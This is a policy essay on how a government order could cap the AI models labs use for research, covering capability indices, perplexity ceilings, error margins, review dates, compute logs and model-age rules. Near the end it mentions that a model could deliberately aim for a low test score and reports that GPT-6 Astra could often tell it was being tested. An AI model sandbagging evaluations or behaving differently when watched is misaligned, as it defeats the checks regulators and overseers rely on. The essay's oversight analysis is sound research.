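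The software around a model can matter just as much. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The standard software gives a fairer comparison between developers, but a laboratory would use its best software for research, so an order about research should probably use the higher score.

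Tests of research skill fit the order's purpose best, but so far they are imprecise. On Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark, the interval for Claude Opus 5.5's efficiency includes the scores of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses no test scores and counts AI agents as automating most of a laboratory's research once the laboratory would lose more productivity by giving them up than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. This is close to a direct measure of residual research speed, but no laboratory will try either experiment, so the answer would come from estimates and staff surveys. Clymer and colleagues also say they intended their thresholds to help people communicate about risk, not to trigger action.

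That leaves a general index such as the ECI, which an odd result on one benchmark barely affects. The AI Futures Project suggests adding private tests, which companies can't train their models for, and possibly giving more weight to risky abilities such as automating AI research. Such an index would be better than the public one, but it hasn't been built yet.

### Pachocki's common ceiling

In his November essay for OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a level of capability and not exceed it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Unlike a limit in a halt order, which restricts the models researchers use, his would restrict the models developers build.

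He suggests perplexity as one of the measures. Its logarithm is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. The table shows his figures, as listed by Free Press Journal, and the typical probability of the correct token that each implies. The probabilities assume natural logarithms, the usual convention.

| Log-perplexity | What Pachocki links to it | Typical probability of the correct token |
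|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation | 37% |
| 0.91 | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| Below 0.8 | Major new abilities in hacking and mathematics | Above 45% |
| 0.76 | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further major abilities, not yet known | About 50% |

The last row is an extrapolation (Exame, 2026), not a proposed ceiling. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date.

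The main objection to a perplexity limit is that perplexity doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki himself gives step-by-step reasoning as the main example. As thezvi pointed out, perplexity changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. The ECI score rose from 126 to 153 between the same models. A perplexity ceiling just above GPT-4's level of ability could have allowed that 27-point rise, which is almost two years of progress at the recent pace.

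Scores from different developers also aren't directly comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of text equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one splits the text into 250 tokens and the other into 330, their log-perplexities per token are 0.80 and 0.61. A rule that halts training when log-perplexity falls below 0.70 would stop only the second developer.

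Dividing a model's loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens makes it possible to compare models that split text differently. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, suggested this when he published a score of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base model, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. He could compare the two directly only because Microsoft uses OpenAI's way of splitting text and has access to OpenAI's test data. Exame reports that the data comes from OpenAI's internal code, so most other developers would need a different shared test.

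A company could also manipulate the score. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thinks a developer could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities the developer cares about. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most measures, unless the developer sabotages the model on the test data. Inspectors could make such sabotage harder by keeping the test data secret.

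Stein-Perlman's more basic objection to any limit on what developers train is that their algorithms would keep improving during that time, so the next model could be much stronger as soon as the limit ended. A restriction on research use at least slows that improvement.

Perplexity would be useful as a second measure in an agreement about pretraining, partly because a developer can measure it during the run, before the model is ready to use. It would work poorly as the only measure for a halt order.

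### How much margin a limit needs

Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval for almost every ECI score. The intervals for the strongest models of summer 2026 are four to six points wide, while a new leader typically scores two points more than the previous one. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8), and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 157.7 (155.6 to 159.8).

There is about a 5% chance that a model's true score is below its interval and about a 5% chance that it is above. A limit can therefore separate two models, with at most a 5% risk of misplacing either, only if the stronger model's interval lies entirely above the weaker model's. The table shows the gap in scores that this requires, which is the distance from the stronger model's score to the bottom of its interval plus the distance from the weaker model's score to the top of its interval.

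| Stronger model | Weaker model | Actual gap in points | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.8 | 3.9 |

A limit needs a gap of about five points between the halted model and the best model it allows, or more than four months of progress. None of these pairs has a gap that large, although Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 come close. The ten points between Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 would be enough if their intervals are about as wide as the others'. In September, Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. That seems too strong for models half a year apart, but it is fair for successive releases.

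Some of the error probably affects neighbouring models in the same way. Epoch's intervals tend to be wider for models that score further from GPT-5, whose score is fixed at 150. The interval for GPT-5.1, which scored almost the same as GPT-5, is only 2.3 points wide, while Fable 5's is 6.4. If the scale above 150 is slightly off, the error affects both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, so the difference between them is more reliable than either score.

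An order could define the limit relative to a reference model, for example "no model that scores more than two points above Claude Opus 4.8", instead of using a bare number. It should also name the edition of Epoch's index, because Epoch changed its method in 2026 and a revision could move a model across the limit even if the model hasn't changed.

### From a target speed to a number

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra was the strongest public model, with 166 index points. If the government wanted a limit that would slow OpenAI's research to three quarters of its speed, and each index point made research 5% faster, the conversion formula would give a gap of −ln(0.75)/0.05, or 5.75 points. The limit would then be about 160 points.

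The gain per point is the most uncertain part of this calculation. If it is 2%, the same target needs a gap of 14.4 points and a limit near 152. If it is 9%, the gap is 3.2 points and the limit is about 163. The index's error margins are small compared with this 11-point range. The target may also be impossible to reach, because the floor would be above three quarters if the total uplift were below 1.33.

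The order must also say what happens to models whose intervals include 160, because this changes which substitute OpenAI can use. The table includes OpenAI's own models and open-weight models that Epoch had scored by early August, with an assumed gain of 5% per point.

| Rule for the margin of error | Best model OpenAI could use | Gap to Astra | Residual research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar a model only if its whole interval is above 160 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | 4.3 | 0.81 |
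| Compare the central score with 160 | GPT-5.6 Terra, 158.9 | 7.1 | 0.70 |
| Allow a model only if its whole interval is below 160 | Kimi K3 (open-weight), 157.3 | 8.7 | 0.65 |

None of the rules gives exactly 0.75, because no allowed model has exactly the gap the formula requires. The strict rule is sensible if the government fears any model above the limit. It also gives developers a reason to let testers run more benchmarks, since a narrower interval could get a model approved, whereas the lenient rule gives them a reason to allow fewer.

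An official who mainly wanted to bar Astra could set the limit in the widest gap between existing models. In this example, that gap is between Fable 5 at 162.5 and Astra at 166, but at 3.5 points it is still narrower than the margin calculated above.

### Why the number needs a review date

A fixed limit on every model used in AI research holds research back more as stronger models appear. If the best models still gained 14 points a year, a limit 5.75 points behind Astra in September would be almost 13 points behind the best model by March, and the residual speed would fall from 0.75 to 0.53. The fall would be smaller in practice because the limit would slow progress.

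A limit that covers only a developer's own models loosens as open-weight models pass it. Kimi K3 was less than three points below 160 when Moonshot released it in July. If open-weight models improve by 14 points a year, one would pass 160 in little more than two months. A laboratory could then do its research with an open-weight model better than any of its own that the order allowed. An order that also covered open-weight models would prevent this, but foreign developers and anyone else outside the order could still use them.

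The open-weight lag also changes over time. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models were three to six months behind the best, and the gap may since have grown to as much as nine months. US chip restrictions and stronger defences against distillation have made it harder for Chinese laboratories, which publish many of these models, to keep up. A company that relied on open-weight models would have a residual speed of 0.79 with a four-month lag and 0.59 with a nine-month lag.

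A limit on American laboratories could widen the lag further, because Chinese laboratories would have less to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. If the lag did widen, an official who assumed that open-weight models would keep improving at last year's rate would raise the limit too fast.

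A review date lets regulators measure these changes instead of guessing them in advance. Three months is a reasonable interval. The best score would rise by about 3.5 points in that time, which is less than the five-point margin, so more frequent reviews would mostly respond to measurement error. At each review, officials would score the reference model, the strongest internal models and the best open-weight model on the same edition of the index, then recalculate the gap. The order should also specify what happens if nobody holds the review, for example that the limit rises by 3.5 points. Otherwise the limit could become tighter just because a busy agency missed a review.

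### Checking which model did the work

Inspectors need a record of which model each research job used. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a log designed for a rule on compute shares and suggest it could also verify model-age rules. Each company would record every computing job and the chip-hours it used. For a research job, the log would list the owner, the code, the data, the agent that started it and any agents it started. For a trained model that staff use internally, the log would list the model, the account, the amount of text and any research jobs the model launched.

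An inspector could then pick a training experiment, find the agent that launched it and look up which model that agent was running. The log wouldn't show that a researcher had asked a barred model for a plan and typed the plan into a permitted one, or that an outside firm had used its own machines to do work with the barred model.

Dean and Larsen propose that the company publish a summary of its compute use, perhaps every two weeks, and that an independent auditor verify it. They admit that the basic version wouldn't withstand a company determined to cheat, but argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. An error of that size is a bigger problem for a capability limit than for a compute rule. Choosing which experiments to run takes a small fraction of the compute needed to run them, so a barred model could do its most valuable work within that margin.

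Spot checks have the same problem. The published summary would describe perhaps 30 projects chosen at random from the work that the company classes as not advancing capabilities, with projects that use more compute more likely to be chosen. If 10% of that compute went to forbidden research, the sample would include at least one forbidden project 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30). If a barred model used only 0.5% of it for planning, the sample would include that work 14% of the time. To check a capability limit, inspectors should therefore also look at every job, however small, that used a barred model.

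A log records a model's name but not its score, so someone also has to test new internal models before staff use them in research. Clymer and colleagues suggest that governments continuously evaluate the models companies use internally, as testing bodies already do with models before release. An order could treat any model as above the limit until its tests are finished. Developers would then have a reason to give testers access quickly, and testers would need enough staff to avoid becoming the main delay. A developer or a model could also deliberately aim for a low score. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* reports that testers found GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested.

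### What counts as AI research

Chan and colleagues define AI research as all the activities involved in developing and improving AI systems, including safety and security research. An order using that definition would stop safety staff from using the strongest model unless it exempted them. Dean and Larsen use a narrower category, which covers work that has any positive effect on capabilities, including safety work that improves them as a side benefit. It includes experiments to improve algorithms or data, producing and filtering training data, training stronger models, and using models internally to help with any of these. They concede that the category has many edge cases. Their test for work outside the category is that a company shouldn't be able to get large capability gains from it.

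Reinforcement learning complicates a limit on use because the developer has to run the new model to train it. Dean and Larsen count these runs as internal use. If a halt order did the same, it would effectively ban training any model above the limit. An official who wants to restrict only research help should say that a model may take part in its own training but may not write code, choose experiments or produce training data for another model.

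The exemption for safety testing should name the activities it covers, such as measuring dangerous abilities, looking for the fault that caused the halt and monitoring other agents. Staff could register each exempt project before it starts and keep its results in a separate store that capability researchers can't open, though a safety researcher could still tell a colleague what worked. Inspectors would see both the project's stated purpose and the jobs it ran, which would stop the most obvious abuse, where a team labels its usual work "safety" to keep using the strongest model.

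### What a model-age rule needs

An inspector enforcing a model-age rule needs the same log of which model did each job, plus the date when each model's training ended, but no test scores. A company that logs its computing jobs already has a record of when a model's training stopped using chips, and faking it would mean falsifying records of a very large amount of compute. Further training makes the date less clear, but the dispute is then about a definition and the company's logs rather than whether a model scores 159 or 161.

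Anthropic has begun applying a mild version of the rule to itself. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), when a new model is ahead of all earlier ones, the company now waits 14 days before letting staff use it to develop later models. Safety work is exempt. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. At the usual pace of progress and a gain of 5% per point, a 14-day wait leaves a residual speed of about 0.97, and a wait of 60 to 90 days leaves 0.89 to 0.84.

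The 60 to 90 days correspond to a gap of only 2.3 to 3.5 points. A date can reliably impose a restriction that small, but a capability limit couldn't, because the error margins are larger than the gap.

Anthropic's version is less simple because it applies only to a model that "advances the frontier". Somebody has to decide whether a new model does, and a typical two-point improvement on the index is too small to show this conclusively. Applying the wait to every new model would avoid this judgement, and staff would lose almost nothing by waiting for a model that isn't better than the ones they have.

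elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, allow two versions of an age rule. A company may do research with models that are at least a set number of months old, or with any model no more capable than the ones it trained that long ago. The second version would prevent a company from improving an old model and still calling it old. But it brings back the need for tests, although inspectors would only have to compare two models from the same developer. They slightly prefer a cap on the share of compute that goes to capability research. Politics aside, they would combine the cap with an age rule or a fixed capability limit, because the cap slows research immediately and the other rules have more effect later.

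Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected that Amodei's plan depends on a regulator whose own conduct nobody checks. This objection applies to any of these rules, but the agency would have more discretion under a capability limit than under an age rule, because it would choose the tests, interpret the margins and reset the level at each review. If it published the scores, the edition of the index and the reasons for each new level, outsiders could repeat most of the calculation, at least for models the public can use.
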